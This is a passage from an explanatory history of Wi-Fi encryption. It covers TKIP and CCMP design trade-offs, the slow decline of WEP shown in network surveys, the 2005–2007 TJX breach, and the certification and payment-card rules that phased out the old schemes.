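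Such a drastic response to a single packet that fails the Michael check makes sense only if these failures are rarely accidents. Radio noise often damages packets, but a separate 32-bit checksum catches almost all of the damaged ones before the receiver compares their Michael codes. Ferguson considered a terrible connection with 1,000 damaged packets a second. One of them would pass the checksum by chance about every 50 days (2³² ÷ 1,000 seconds).

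The rule did give troublemakers a new way to shut down a network, by sending forged packets. Ferguson replied that anyone with a transmitter could already jam a radio network, and that some existing methods were harder to trace. This defence is reasonable for a home or office, where an occasional outage is a nuisance, but weaker for a network that people depend on all the time.

Ferguson was frank about the design's risks. In the paper, under the heading "The sins of Michael", Ferguson admits to inventing a new kind of function with barely enough security, putting it into use untested, and relying on other parts of the system to keep it safe. When someone on a cryptography mailing list asked whether the researchers who broke WEP had examined Michael, Ferguson (2002) replied in *DOS attack on WPA 802.11?* that it was "very much an on-the-edge design". The paper calls TKIP "really a kludge"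 and recommends phasing it out as soon as possible. Ferguson wanted all new devices to use AES, with TKIP only for communicating with devices that could not.

### CCMP, the design for new equipment

CCMP replaces RC4 with AES, the cipher the US government adopted as its standard in 2001. AES uses a key to turn a 16-byte block into another 16 bytes that look random to anyone without the key. CCMP uses AES in two ways.

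To encrypt, a device runs AES on a series of numbered inputs and XORs the results with the data. Let *K* be the key, *N* a value that includes the packet's 48-bit sequence number, and *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on the blocks of data. The encrypted blocks are

*C*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ ⊕ AES_*K*(*N*, *i*)

This resembles WEP's use of a keystream, but *N* never repeats under the same key, so neither does the keystream.

To detect tampering, the device also passes the data through AES in a chain. In simplified form,

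*T*ᵢ = AES_*K*(*T*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *P*ᵢ)

Each result feeds into the next, and the first eight bytes of the last result become the integrity code, which the device encrypts and sends with the packet. Changing a single bit of the data changes every later result unpredictably, so an attacker cannot adjust the code to match, as they could with WEP's checksum. The code also covers most of the packet's header. The code is the same length as a Michael code but far stronger, so CCMP doesn't need the one-minute rule. CCMP also drops WEP's checksum.

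The drawback was the amount of computing. Walker's slides give these estimates for doing the work in software on a busy network:

| Task | Instructions needed | Instructions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Michael | 5 per byte | about 3.5 million |
| TKIP key mixing | 200 per packet | about 0.3 million |
| AES in CCMP | 40 per byte | about 30 million |

Michael and the key mixing together come to 3.8 million, just inside the budget of 4 million. CCMP needs more than seven times the budget, so an early access point running it in software would have managed about a seventh of its normal speed. The access point's RC4 circuit could not help because CCMP uses AES. The processor on a typical wireless card was also too slow, at 10 million instructions a second. A laptop's main processor could often have done the work, but this would have required rewriting the drivers, and the access point would still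 have needed replacing.

The group first planned to use AES in a mode called OCB, which encrypts data and protects it from tampering in a single pass, with about half the computing that CCMP needs. OCB was subject to patent claims, and in July 2003 the group dropped it in favour of the mode now used in CCMP, which Ferguson and two colleagues had proposed in January 2002. But OCB would still have needed 15 million instructions a second, which was too many for early access points, so their owners could not have used it even without the patent claims.

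### Releasing the stopgap first

The Wi-Fi Alliance, the renamed manufacturers' group that had played down WEP's flaws in 2001, decided not to wait for the full standard, 802.11i. Its chairman, Dennis Eaton, said in InternetNews' *WPA* that the standard was still about a year away, which was "a little too long". The alliance took the parts of the draft that were ready, including TKIP, and named them Wi-Fi Protected Access, or WPA.

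The Wi-Fi Alliance announced WPA on 31 October 2002 and expected most manufacturers to offer updates for products already in use. It reported on 29 April 2003 that the first products had passed its tests (Wi-Fi Alliance, 2003).

The IEEE ratified the full standard, 802.11i, on 24 June 2004, about a year after the mid-2003 date that Stuart Kerry, the committee's chair, had predicted. On 1 September the Wi-Fi Alliance (2004) announced the first products certified for WPA2, its name for the full standard, which differed from WPA mainly in using AES. Releasing WPA early gave owners better protection about 16 months before they could have bought certified WPA2 equipment. The new standard still defines WEP, for backward compatibility (IEEE, 2004).

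### Was TKIP worth it?

For owners whose equipment could take the update, TKIP was a large improvement at little cost. It stopped the known attacks that recovered WEP keys, including those that took less than a minute by 2007. But owners depended on manufacturers to produce the update. Many wireless cards sold since 1999 could run WPA with new firmware, but most access points from before 2003 apparently never got an update because they needed more extensive changes. So Walker's doubts about old hardware were partly right, even though the design fitted the budget.

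TKIP lasted about six years before anyone published a practical attack on it. In November 2008, Martin Beck and Erik Tews announced one that worked even if the network had a strong password. By their account, an attacker with 12 to 15 minutes' access could read one short packet and send seven of their own. This partial break did not reveal the network's password or the key that encrypted the traffic, so the attacker could not use it to join the network, as they could with attacks on WEP.

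The attack exploited the old checksum, which TKIP had kept only because WEP circuits could not omit it. It also recovered Michael's secret key for one direction of traffic, without the half a million guesses in Ferguson's calculation. Ferguson had assumed that encryption would keep the codes hidden, and had warned that any weakness in the encryption could expose Michael's key. So the estimate of a year was correct for the attack it described, but could not be used to predict how long TKIP would last.

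By then TKIP's successor had been on sale for four years, and Ferguson advised phasing TKIP out as soon as possible, but that did not happen quickly. The 2012 revision of the Wi-Fi standard deprecated TKIP, discouraging its use without removing it. The Wi-Fi Alliance's *Removal of TKIP from Wi-Fi Devices* (2015) warned that TKIP no longer protected homes or businesses sufficiently. It still let certified products offer TKIP as the only encryption, through a less prominent settings menu, to support old devices.

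Schepers, Ranganathan and Vanhoef (2019), in *Practical Side-Channel Attacks against WPA-TKIP*, surveyed networks in Boston, Hasselt (Belgium) and Leipzig (Germany) in December 2018. Of 23,926 encrypted networks, 10,722 (44.81%) still supported TKIP. The share ranged from 28% in Leipzig to 58% in Hasselt, so the overall figure is a rough guide to the rest of the world. An earlier study found 57.52% in April 2016, which suggests a decline, though the two surveys may have covered different places.

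Many networks that supported TKIP also offered CCMP, and a modern laptop on one of them would use CCMP for its own traffic. But messages for everyone on the network have to be readable by the oldest device allowed on it, so a mixed network sends those with TKIP. Modern laptops must then accept TKIP messages too, even when no old device is present. Some of the attacks that Schepers and colleagues demonstrated worked through these shared messages. Their attacks recovered a Michael key in one to four minutes and got around the existing countermeasures. They did not work on CCMP, which checks each fragment of a packet before the device acts on it. WPA2 has had problems of its own, including a flaw in how devices install their keys that researchers published in 2017, but that flaw was in the steps around CCMP, not in the cipher.

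The survey doesn't show that releasing TKIP was a mistake. Without it, owners of old equipment would have had to keep WEP or buy new devices, and in 2003 they could not yet buy certified WPA2 equipment. The case for TKIP was much weaker by 2018, when every product certified in the previous 12 years had been required to support WPA2. Most networks that still allowed TKIP were probably doing so for very old devices or because nobody had changed a setting. The designers had said clearly that TKIP was temporary but had set no date for ending it.

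The people who maintained the Wi-Fi standard also found it hard to remove WEP from the text. *Resolution for WEP/TKIP removal CIDs* (Smith, 2018), a proposal to the IEEE committee, records the arguments. Some members wanted to delete both WEP and TKIP because they were insecure and nobody was maintaining the text. Others pointed out that products on the market still used them, and worried about the legal position of manufacturers whose products would suddenly not comply. In a straw poll, 15 members favoured removing both, 6 opposed it, and nobody supported leaving the text as it was, but the group could not reach a consensus. Schepers and colleagues report that members voted in May 2018 to keep both. They also say that the IEEE had not yet deprecated TKIP, but this seems to be an error, because the existing text, as quoted by Smith, reads "The use of TKIP is deprecated."

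Four years later, in *WEP removal*, Malinen (2022) proposed deleting WEP as an encryption scheme in its own right and marking TKIP as obsolete. Jouni Malinen was the developer who had told a mailing list in 2002 that WEP was not secure. Eighteen years after the IEEE ratified WEP's successor, some of the WEP text still had to stay in the standard, because TKIP, the stopgap, is built around WEP and its definition refers to those passages.

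## How long did networks take to leave WEP?

Nobody keeps a register of wireless networks, so the evidence on WEP's decline comes from people who counted networks themselves. Several times a second, an access point broadcasts a short unencrypted message called a beacon, which gives the network's name, the device's hardware address and the kinds of encryption it accepts. Anyone can log beacons from the street without joining a network. Hobbyists call this wardriving, because many of them do it by car.

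The longest comparison spans 20 years in Clontarf, a suburb of Dublin. Malone, Murphy and Duffy counted 21 networks there with a laptop in 2002 (*Wi-Fi Deployment in Dublin*). Three used WEP, then the only standard encryption, and the rest were open. When the researchers followed roughly the same routes with a tablet in August 2022, they found 13,570 networks, of which 22 still used WEP.

The only data for the years in between come from separate surveys of different places. Bittau and colleagues counted networks in London and around Seattle for their 2006 paper, to check the popular belief that hardly anyone still used WEP. Tews and colleagues reported two German surveys when they published their 2007 attack. The security company Sophos later sent researchers through several cities by bicycle. Dark Reading's *'Warbiking' Experiment Exposes One In Four Hotspots Have Poor, Or No, Security*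 (2012) covers the London ride. The Sydney results, probably from 2014, appear in Stilgherrian's column *Ancient vulnerabilities are geddon in the way of security*, and Sophos (2014) published figures for San Diego.

Kaspersky's *Research on unsecured Wi-Fi networks across the world* was a much larger count, covering almost 32 million hotspots that the security company's customers had accessed. *A systematic methodology for continuous WLAN abundance and security analysis* (Lindroos, Hakkala and Virtanen, 2021) surveyed three districts of a Finnish city. *In Numeris Veritas* (Kampourakis, Smiliotopoulos and colleagues, 2025) identified industrial networks in WiGLE, a public database of scans uploaded by volunteers.

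| Date | Place and sample | WEP, % of all networks | WEP, % of encrypted networks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Clontarf, Dublin; 21 networks | 14 | 100 | Malone and colleagues |
| 2006 | London; 400 | about 38 | 76 | Bittau and colleagues |
| 2006 | Seattle region; 2,539 | about 43 | 85 | Bittau and colleagues |
| Mid-2006 | Germany | 59.4 | about 77 | Tews and colleagues |
| March 2007 | Germany | 46.3 | about 63 | Tews and colleagues |
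| September 2012 | Central London; 106,874 | 19 | about 21 | Dark Reading |
| Probably 2014 | Sydney; 34,476 | 3.98 | – | Stilgherrian |
| November 2014 | San Diego; 8,048 | 3 | about 4 | Sophos |
| 2016 | Worldwide; almost 32 million | 3.1 | about 4 | Kaspersky |
| 2021 (published) | South-west Finland; 720 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Lindroos and colleagues |
| August 2022 | Clontarf, Dublin; 13,570 | 0.16 | 0.17 | Malone and colleagues |
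| 2025 (published) | Industrial sites worldwide; 1,087 | 6.3 | about 7 | Kampourakis and colleagues |

Where a source gives only one of the two percentages, the other follows from the number of open networks. Some inputs are rough. The 2012 London figure leaves out many cafés and other deliberately open hotspots, and Sophos's count of San Diego networks on WPA or WPA2 (6,768) is 84% of its sample, not the 79% it states. Neither problem changes the results much. WEP protected roughly 40 to 60% of all networks in 2006, and 3 or 4% in most of the later city and worldwide counts before 2020.

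### Percentages of what?

Among encrypted networks, WEP's share was practically the same in Germany (about 77%) as in London (76%). WEP's 59.4% share in Germany is lower because it covers all networks, including the quarter or so that had no encryption. Among all networks, WEP's share was far higher in Germany than in London, because half of London's networks were open.

WEP's share of encrypted networks better measures how far owners who wanted protection had moved to sound encryption. Its share of all networks is more useful for judging how many were exposed through WEP, but that share can also rise when owners turn on WEP on open networks, which makes those networks slightly safer.

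Counting by site gives a different impression again. An undated tally, NetAlly's *Security Types by site and BSSID*, found WEP at 20% of the sites surveyed. That sounds like a lot, but a site counts even if only one of its access points uses WEP. Suppose that each site has 40 access points, an invented number, and that each has the same independent chance *p* of using WEP. Then

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 0.20

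and *p* is about 0.56%, or one access point in 180.

### What a scan from the street can miss

A beacon shows which protection a network offers, but little about how people use it. A WEP network looks as exposed as any other WEP network even if all its users run a VPN, and a WPA2 network looks safe even if its password is easy to guess. Sophos's researchers did not try to test passwords. Phone apps record only part of what the beacon contains. The WiGLE app, for example, doesn't log the cipher that protects messages sent to everyone on a network, so it can miss some remaining use of TKIP (Astillo, Sengupta and Vanhoef, 2026, *Open Challenges for Secure and Scalable Wi-Fi Connectivity in Rural Areas*).

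The equipment affects the count too. In Dublin, the tablet at first went for stretches without reporting any networks, until the researchers switched off Android's limit on how often an app can scan. They also suspected that modern beacons are harder to pick up from a distance than old ones, which would make WEP look slightly more common than it was. A modern router that transmits on two frequency bands can appear as two networks, which would make WEP look less common. Neither effect is big enough to explain a fall from 14% to 0.16%.

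Differences between places matter more. In Kaspersky's 2016 data, 47.9% of hotspots in South Korea used either WEP or no encryption, while about 85% of those in Germany used WPA or WPA2. When 4% of Sydney's networks used WEP, 9.5% of San Francisco's did, and Stilgherrian presumed this was because San Francisco had built its networks earlier. Within London, the Sophos researchers found the worst protection on streets with many small businesses. Residential areas were better protected, often because internet providers' routers came with WPA2 switched on. The change of city therefore probably explains much of the drop from London in 2012 to Sydney two years later.

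Kaspersky's count is also biased because it includes only hotspots that its customers' devices had accessed, so it would miss a forgotten WEP network that nobody joined. The company's press release, *1 in 4 Wi-Fi Hotspots Just Waiting to Be Hacked* (2016), gives 28% as the share of unsecured hotspots, but nearly all of these were open, and only 3.1% of all hotspots used WEP.

WiGLE's totals are even harder to interpret, because the database keeps networks that nobody has seen lately in case they still exist. *WiGLE Breaks The 2,000,000 Mark* (Forta, 2005) reported that it held over 2 million networks in January 2005, 53% of them without WEP. A contributor to the online discussion *Is WEP still a thing?* (2018) noted that many of WiGLE's WEP entries had not been updated for five years or more, and that much of this equipment had probably disappeared. *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2025)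 reports that at least 75% of the access points in WiGLE offer WPA2 or WPA3, but the remaining entries, up to 25%, may likewise include equipment thrown away years ago.

Kampourakis and colleagues tried to avoid this. They started with 43,188 entries whose names suggested industrial use, then removed duplicates, obvious mistakes and anything last seen before 2020, which left 11,973. They then checked each location on satellite images and kept 1,087. Even so, a network last seen in 2020 could count towards a figure published in 2025.

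### Three years of engineering, then the rest

Producing a successor was the quick part. From August 2001, when Fluhrer and colleagues showed how to calculate the shared key, it took 20 months until the first WPA products passed their tests and just over three years until buyers could get certified WPA2 equipment. (Counting from Walker's warning in October 2000 adds ten months.)

The successors took longer to reach most networks. In 2006, WPA and WPA2 together protected 24% of encrypted networks in the London sample and 15% around Seattle. WPA2 alone protected 4% and 1%. The German survey of March 2007 implies a combined share of about 37%. By September 2012, about 73% of all networks in Sophos's London survey used one or the other. They therefore overtook WEP between those two surveys, roughly three to eight years after the IEEE ratified the full standard.

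Narrowing the date further takes some guesswork. WEP's share of encrypted networks in Germany fell by 14 percentage points in about nine months, and at that rate it would have dropped below half around the end of 2007. But this estimate uses two surveys that may have covered different streets. The date for WPA2 alone is less precise, because many surveys group it with WPA. Lindroos and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in Auckland, New Zealand, in which 71% of networks used WPA2.

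WEP then took about another decade or more to nearly disappear, defined here as falling below 1% of all networks. The Finnish survey published in 2021 found WEP on 7 of 720 networks, just under 1%, but with so small a count the true share could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2%. Dublin's share in 2022 was clearly below 1%. This last stage took about 14 years if the crossover was in 2007, or about ten if it was in 2012. Either place could have fallen below 1% some years before it was surveyed.

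WEP took about twenty years to nearly disappear after it was broken, though engineers needed only the first three to develop its replacement. Networks were slow to drop WEP even after better attacks appeared. When Sophos surveyed London's wireless networks by bicycle in 2012, about 20,000 of those it passed still used WEP, although a method that recovered a key in under a minute had been public for five years.

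### A simple model of turnover

Some of this delay is what ordinary replacement would produce. Suppose that every network starts with old equipment, and that each year owners replace a fixed fraction *r* of whatever old equipment is left. After *t* years the share remaining is

*S* = (1 − *r*)^*t*

If *r* is 20%, 80% remains after one year, 64% after two and 10.7% after ten. The 20% and the other two rates below are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

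| Replaced each year | Years until half remains | Years until 10% remains | Years until 1% remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 21.9 | 43.7 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 20.6 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 6.5 | 12.9 |

Under this model, WEP's share takes as long to fall from 2% to 1% as from 100% to 50%, so the decline can have a long tail even if no owners are unusually stubborn. If the decline starts in mid-2004, the 20% row has WEP's share reaching 50% in 2007 and 10% in late 2014, which is not far from what the surveys found.

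It would be a mistake to conclude that owners really replaced a fifth of their WEP equipment each year, because the number of networks was also growing. If the total grows by a fraction *g* each year and all the new networks use the successor, the old share becomes

*S* = ((1 − *r*) / (1 + *g*))^*t*

If *r* is zero, so that nobody replaces anything, and *g* is 25%, the old share falls along the same curve as before, because 1 ÷ 1.25 is 0.8. With 20% replacement and no growth, about 107,000 of a million old networks remain after ten years. With 25% growth and no replacement, all million remain, among 9.3 million networks in total. A survey from the street would find that 10.7% of networks are old in both cases.

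The number of networks did grow on this scale. In the surveys that Lindroos and colleagues review, Auckland went from 236 networks in 2003 to 4,077 in 2015, or about 27% a year. Clontarf's total grew by an average of 38% a year over two decades. WEP's share there fell almost ninetyfold, but the number of WEP networks rose from 3 to 22.

The same thing may have happened in London, where two surveys, taken at face value, show WEP's share of all networks halving between 2006 and 2012. If the total number of networks grew as fast as Auckland's, it roughly quadrupled in that time, and the number using WEP about doubled. This is only an illustration, because nobody counted the whole city, but it shows why a falling percentage is poor evidence that owners were upgrading.

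The model also assumes that every new network used the successor, which was not true in the early years. Bittau and colleagues suggested that people still chose WEP in 2006 because it was the only scheme all their devices supported. Some owners of new networks used no encryption. In Perth, Australia, early surveys found that the share of networks using encryption fell as the number of networks rose.

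### Where WEP lasted longest

The model's least realistic assumption is that everyone replaces devices at the same rate. People replace a home router when they change internet provider, but a factory controller may stay in place, untouched, as long as the machine it controls. Suppose that owners replace 90 of every 100 devices at 30% a year and the other ten at only 5%. After ten years, 8.5 of the 100 remain, somewhat fewer than at a uniform 20%. After twenty years, 3.7 remain, about three times as many as at the uniform rate, and nearly all of them are in the slow group.

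Some evidence suggests such a group in business and industry. Of the seven WEP networks in the Finnish survey, five were in the industrial district, two were in the city centre and none were in the suburb. Kampourakis and colleagues' 6.3% for industrial sites is about 40 times the share in Clontarf three years earlier. Palo Alto Networks' *Diving into wireless networks threats* (2013) cites InformationWeek magazine's finding that 15% of business networks still used WEP that year, a much higher share than the bicycle surveys found in Sydney and San Diego soon afterwards.

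The 6% figure for industrial networks may not be typical, because the researchers could find only networks whose names suggested industrial use, such as those containing "Siemens" or "SCADA" (a term for industrial control systems). WiGLE also had no encryption type for 10% of these networks, including every one in Russia. Still, if the true share is close to 6%, WEP has lasted longest in some of the places where an intruder could do serious damage.

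WEP's share in Kaspersky's 2016 survey was only 3.1%, but that came to about a million hotspots. Kaspersky's newest survey, *Wardriving assessment across Mexico*, recorded 84,588 signals in three cities before the 2026 World Cup but grouped WEP with open networks. The combined group was about the same size as the open networks alone, 10 to 12%, so WEP was probably rare there.

### WPA3 is spreading slowly too

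The Wi-Fi Alliance announced WPA2's successor, WPA3, in 2018, and Lindroos and colleagues date the first certified consumer devices to late 2019. Only 2.9% of networks in the Mexican survey used WPA3 (Kaspersky, 2026), as did 1.9% of Kampourakis and colleagues' industrial networks. Kaspersky's *How safe is Wi-Fi in Paris?* found WPA3 on 1,373 of 24,766 hotspots (5.5%) in central Paris shortly before the 2024 Olympics.

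These samples differ too much to show a trend, and a network that accepts both WPA2 and WPA3 could be counted in either category. But all three figures are low for a scheme that has been on sale for years. WPA and WPA2 had reached nearly three quarters of London's networks by 2012, eight years after the first certified WPA2 products.

One likely reason is that WPA2's known flaws are much less serious than WEP's, so owners lose less by waiting. WPA2 probably also benefited from the growth in networks, since millions of people were about to buy their first router when it arrived and its share could grow without anyone giving up an old one. By the time WPA3 arrived, most homes in rich countries already had Wi-Fi, so its spread depends on people replacing equipment that still works.

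## What made owners upgrade, and what did delay cost?

Several groups had to act before a network could stop using WEP. The IEEE wrote the new standard, chip makers built it into their chips, and device makers put the chips or an update into products. The network was protected only after its owner installed the new equipment, switched on the new encryption and set up every laptop and scanner again. Many owners had little reason to do so.

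### Why an owner would wait

After researchers broke WEP, laptops still connected with it, and most users would not have noticed an intruder who had recovered the key. Owners who upgraded therefore spent money and effort on a benefit that was hard to see.

One old device could also keep a whole network on WEP. Suppose a shop has 20 wireless devices, each with a 95% chance (an invented figure) of supporting WPA. The chance that all 20 support it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If any device doesn't, the owner has to replace it, run a second network for the old devices, or stay with WEP. Shops were especially likely to have this problem. Wi-Fi Networking News reported in October 2008 that many stores still used ancient point-of-sale equipment, and that suppliers had kept including WEP long after WPA was widely available.

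Owners also don't bear all the harm from a break-in. If thieves steal card numbers from a shop, banks must issue new cards and someone has to cover the fraudulent purchases. For example, an upgrade that costs $100,000 and removes a 10% chance of a $2 million loss saves $200,000 on average, so it is worth making. But an owner who would bear only a quarter of that loss saves $50,000 on average, and does better financially by waiting.

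### The break-in at TJX

TJX, an American retailer that owns T.J. Maxx and, in Canada, Winners and HomeSense, was still using WEP in its stores when an intruder got into its computer system in July 2005. The fullest public account is *Report of an Investigation into the Security, Collection and Retention* (2007), from a joint inquiry by the privacy commissioners of Canada and Alberta.

The intruder had access in July and September 2005 and again from mid-May 2006 to mid-January 2007. TJX found suspicious software on 18 December 2006 and announced the breach a month later. The breach affected an estimated 45 million payment cards in the United States, Canada, Puerto Rico, Britain and Ireland. The intruder also got names, addresses, and driver's licence and other identity numbers that customers had given when returning goods without a receipt. About 330 of these customers had Canadian addresses.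 The intruder had used deletion software, so TJX could not tell what was in most of the files the intruder had created and downloaded, and the full extent of the theft is uncertain. According to *TJX Financial Data Thefts*, a case summary on a Harvard website, the suspects in a related fraud used stolen data to buy an estimated $8 million of gift cards and electronics.

The TJX intruder probably got in through WEP, but nobody proved this publicly at the time. TJX believed the intruder first entered through the wireless networks of two American stores, possibly by connecting from outside two stores in Miami. The commissioners wrote that weak encryption may have let the intruder reach the servers that held customer data. eWeek noted that earlier press reports had placed the wireless break-in in St. Paul, Minnesota, and that another theory involved a job-application kiosk.

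At the end of September 2005, apparently unaware of the intruder, TJX decided to move its stores to WPA. It began in October. According to one passage of the commissioners' report, it finished in mid-January 2007, but according to another, only the pilot project was complete by then. *Inadequate Security Safeguards Led to TJX breach, Commissioners Say* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2007) gives two years for the whole conversion, which fits the second version better. By September 2007 TJX had told the commissioners that all its stores used WPA.

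The commissioners accepted that such a change takes time to budget and plan, but found that TJX had not made it "within a reasonable period of time." They noted that experts had questioned WEP since 2003 and that in June of that year the IEEE had recommended moving to WPA. Counting from 2003 was lenient, since a method for recovering WEP keys had been public since August 2001.

TJX decided to upgrade in September 2005, after the first intrusion that July. Even on the shorter estimate, the conversion took about 15 months, so TJX would have had to start by around April 2004 to finish before the intrusion. By that April, WPA products had been available for about a year.

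### "Saving money and being PCI-compliant"

After deciding to upgrade, TJX discussed whether to put off some of the spending. Banks suing the company filed internal e-mails in court, and eWeek published extracts. On 23 November 2005 Paul Butka, the chief information officer, wrote that TJX could meet the payment-card industry's security rules (PCI) without the planned WPA upgrade. Most stores could not run WPA without some changes. Butka called WPA best practice but saw a chance to take the money out of the next budget if colleagues agreed the risk was small. Two alternatives were to upgrade one of the smaller divisions first or to upgrade only some of the larger stores.

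Lou Julian, on the IT staff, replied the same day that protection against intruders mattered as much as "saving money and being PCI-compliant", and that TJX was still vulnerable with WEP. In December another employee, Richard Ferraioli, described a draft memo warning that TJX was breaking the card rules by not changing its WEP keys, and that this would become a problem if people found out.

The banks wanted to show that managers had knowingly delayed to save money, so they had a reason to choose the most damaging extracts. *Security Breach*, an academic case study by Xu, Grant and colleagues, also concludes that TJX chose the savings. The e-mails record a proposal to defer spending, but they don't show how much work TJX put off. The proposed deferral also can't explain the first intrusion, which had happened four months earlier. A quicker conversion might have made the intruder's return in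 May 2006 harder, unless the intruder had found another way in by then.

### Was TJX unreasonably slow?

TJX disputed the finding, saying it had acted within a reasonable time and had converted earlier than most retailers. The commissioners agreed that few retailers had moved to WPA, but said some had after assessing their own risks. They added that TJX was the one that suffered the breach, regardless of what other retailers did.

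That last argument is weak, because being the victim doesn't show that a company was more careless than others. The commissioners' argument about the amount of data at stake was better. TJX held millions of card records, some of them from 2002, and had indefinitely kept licence numbers that the commissioners thought it had no good reason to collect. It had not moved card data to a separate, secure server during the upgrade. It also failed to notice the intruder for 17 months, a delay the commissioners thought adequate monitoring would have prevented.

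TJX could have fixed these failings without waiting for new wireless equipment. Deleting old records would have left less to steal, however the intruder got in. In its Canadian stores, details from returns without a receipt were kept on paper until November 2005, so the intruder could not have taken them electronically that year. The intruder probably got in through WEP, but the size of the theft depended on what TJX had stored.

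Only some of the breach's costs are public. Visa fined TJX's card processor $880,000, including $500,000 for the seriousness of the incident. It added $100,000 a month because TJX was storing card data that the rules prohibited it from keeping. Processors usually pass such fines on to the retailer. TJX also agreed to a settlement with Visa of up to $40.9 million, according to eWeek's *An Early Holiday Gift for TJX*. Banks and bankers' associations had sued to recover the cost of replacing customers' cards, according to American Banker's *Wireless Networks When Merchants Bleed Data*. The commissioners thought that upgrading would arguably have cost less than recovering from a breach, but gave no figure for either.

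TJX later settled with the attorneys general of 40 states and the District of Columbia, on terms set out in the Arizona Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. The settlement required the company to replace any remaining WEP systems in its stores with wired systems, WPA or something at least as secure. That requirement probably changed little, since TJX had already reported finishing the work. The company also had to separate systems holding personal information from the rest of its network and monitor them for intruders.

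### New products had to support something better

Industry bodies used several rules to move people off WEP. Most applied only to new products.

| Date | Rule | Did it cover equipment already in use? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | Wi-Fi Alliance requires WPA in newly certified products | No |
| March 2006 | Wi-Fi Alliance requires WPA2 in newly certified products | No |
| 31 March 2009 | Payment-card industry bars new WEP systems after this date | No |
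| 30 June 2010 | Payment-card industry bars all WEP on card networks after this date | Yes |
| 2011 to 2014 (planned) | Wi-Fi Alliance removes TKIP and WEP from newly certified products | No |

The Wi-Fi Alliance had influence over manufacturers because buyers looked for its certification label. In eWeek's *Wi-Fi Alliance to Promote WLAN Security*, the chief technology officer of a New York legal aid organisation describes using the Wi-Fi sticker to rule out products that could not run WPA. The Alliance made WPA compulsory for certification in September 2003, five months after the first products passed its tests.

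The Wi-Fi Alliance waited 18 months to require WPA2 in certified products. Its *WPA2 Security Now Mandatory for Wi-Fi CERTIFIED Products* (2006) reported that nearly 600 products had already been certified for WPA2 voluntarily. Some manufacturers would therefore have offered it without the rule, but the rule also applied to those that had not. Certified products had to support WPA2, but their owners could still choose WEP.

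In 2007, more than a year after WPA2 became compulsory, the wireless security company AirDefense checked nearly 5,000 access points in American and European shopping districts. Security Today's *Survey Finds Wireless Data Security Vulnerabilities In Retail Stores* (2007) reports that 25% used WEP, 25% had no encryption and 49% used WPA or WPA2. Some large retailers had set up WPA but left WEP switched on, so attackers could still get in through WEP.

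AirDefense, by then part of Motorola, repeated the survey in late 2008 with 7,940 access points. WEP's share was again 25%, and only 7% of retailers used WPA2, according to Retail IT Insights' *Motorola Global Survey Shows Retailers Working To Improve Wireless Network Security* (2009). The second survey added Seoul and Sydney, so the two samples are not strictly comparable. The company also sold products to fix the problems it was counting. Still, the surveys show no sign that the certification rule was quickly removing WEP from shops.

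Retailers had begun encrypting more of their Wi-Fi networks before any deadline. Richard Rushing, who ran the surveys, recalled in Datamation's *Security Sweep Finds Retailers Wi-Fi Networks at Risk* that 85 to 90% of retail networks had been unencrypted a few years earlier.

### The payment-card deadlines

The card companies could pressure owners directly, because a shop that breaks their rules can lose the ability to take cards. At first they used this power cautiously. Visa knew of TJX's security problems in late 2005 but allowed it to remain non-compliant until the end of 2008, according to court documents reported in *Visa Gave TJX Until 2009 to Get PCI Compliant* (Schuman, 2007).

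The payment card industry's security standard moved away from WEP in stages. Version 1.1 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2006), from September of that year, barred merchants from relying on WEP alone but allowed it alongside WPA, a VPN or the encryption that web browsers use. The Canadian commissioners wrote that this version made WPA compulsory, which is stricter than the text. Merchants that kept WEP had to use the longer keys and change them every three months. Quarterly changes gave little protection against the attack published the following year, which took less than a minute, so these merchants were protected mainly by the second layer of encryption.

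Version 1.2, released in October 2008, ended this compromise by barring merchants from installing new WEP systems after 31 March 2009 and from using WEP at all after 30 June 2010. Merchants had 21 months' notice of the final deadline, which came almost exactly six years after the IEEE ratified WEP's full replacement.

The ban covered networks that carried card data or were connected to systems that did. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Wireless Guideline* (2009) gives the example of a wireless network used only for tracking stock. If nothing separates it from the card systems, an intruder could use it to reach them, so the ban applies. A retailer could put a firewall between the two and keep its old scanners on WEP. This would protect the card data, but a survey of networks taken from the street would still find WEP even if every retailer had complied.

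Some owners delayed upgrading. In August 2009 the law firm Proskauer wrote in *WEP vs WPA What You Need to Know* that many companies were still using WEP. In January 2010 Out-Law News warned retailers and caterers that they had six months to replace old systems or risk losing the right to process cards.

The British branch of eduroam, a network service that lets university students and staff connect at one another's institutions, set a similar condition. It had not permitted WEP since May 2009. But its rules also kept some institutions from finishing the upgrade, because they required support for WPA so that old devices could still connect. WPA had known weaknesses by then. Several institutions wanted to switch it off, and the operators dropped the requirement in September 2010, according to Jisc's *Advisory* (2010).

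### Removing the old schemes from new products

In 2010 the Wi-Fi Alliance planned to stop certifying products that offered the old schemes. CWNP's *So Long Insecurity* (2010), a blog post from a company that trains wireless engineers, lists the dates:

- From January 2011, access points could no longer offer WPA with TKIP alone, and from 2012 the same applied to all devices.
- From January 2013, access points could no longer offer WEP, and from 2014 no certified device could.
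- Also from 2014, devices could no longer offer the mixed mode that accepts both TKIP and AES.

Dark Reading (2010) saw no reason why WEP, the weaker scheme, should outlast TKIP by two years. One possible reason is that some old devices supported only WEP, so removing it would have cut them off. The article also observed that buyers kept finding WEP and TKIP in new products and had no reason to think them unsafe. At that year's RSA conference, which security professionals attend, more than 60% of wireless access points and devices still used WEP or TKIP.

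The plan to phase out TKIP fell behind schedule. In March 2015, more than a year after mixed mode was due to disappear, the Wi-Fi Alliance still allowed it in certified products to support old devices. Even on schedule, the plan would have affected only products not yet certified, and nobody had to remove an old access point.

New technology made it easier to drop the old schemes. 802.11n, a faster version of Wi-Fi, prohibited TKIP, so people who bought equipment for its speed had to use better encryption to get that speed. The IEEE later barred both WEP and TKIP from the 6 GHz radio band. The ban didn't disconnect anyone because no existing Wi-Fi devices used that band.

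### Secure settings from the factory

Many owners never change a device's default settings. AirDefense found shop networks still using factory settings, some with names such as "POS WIFI" that revealed their purpose. A secure default protects these owners even if they do nothing.

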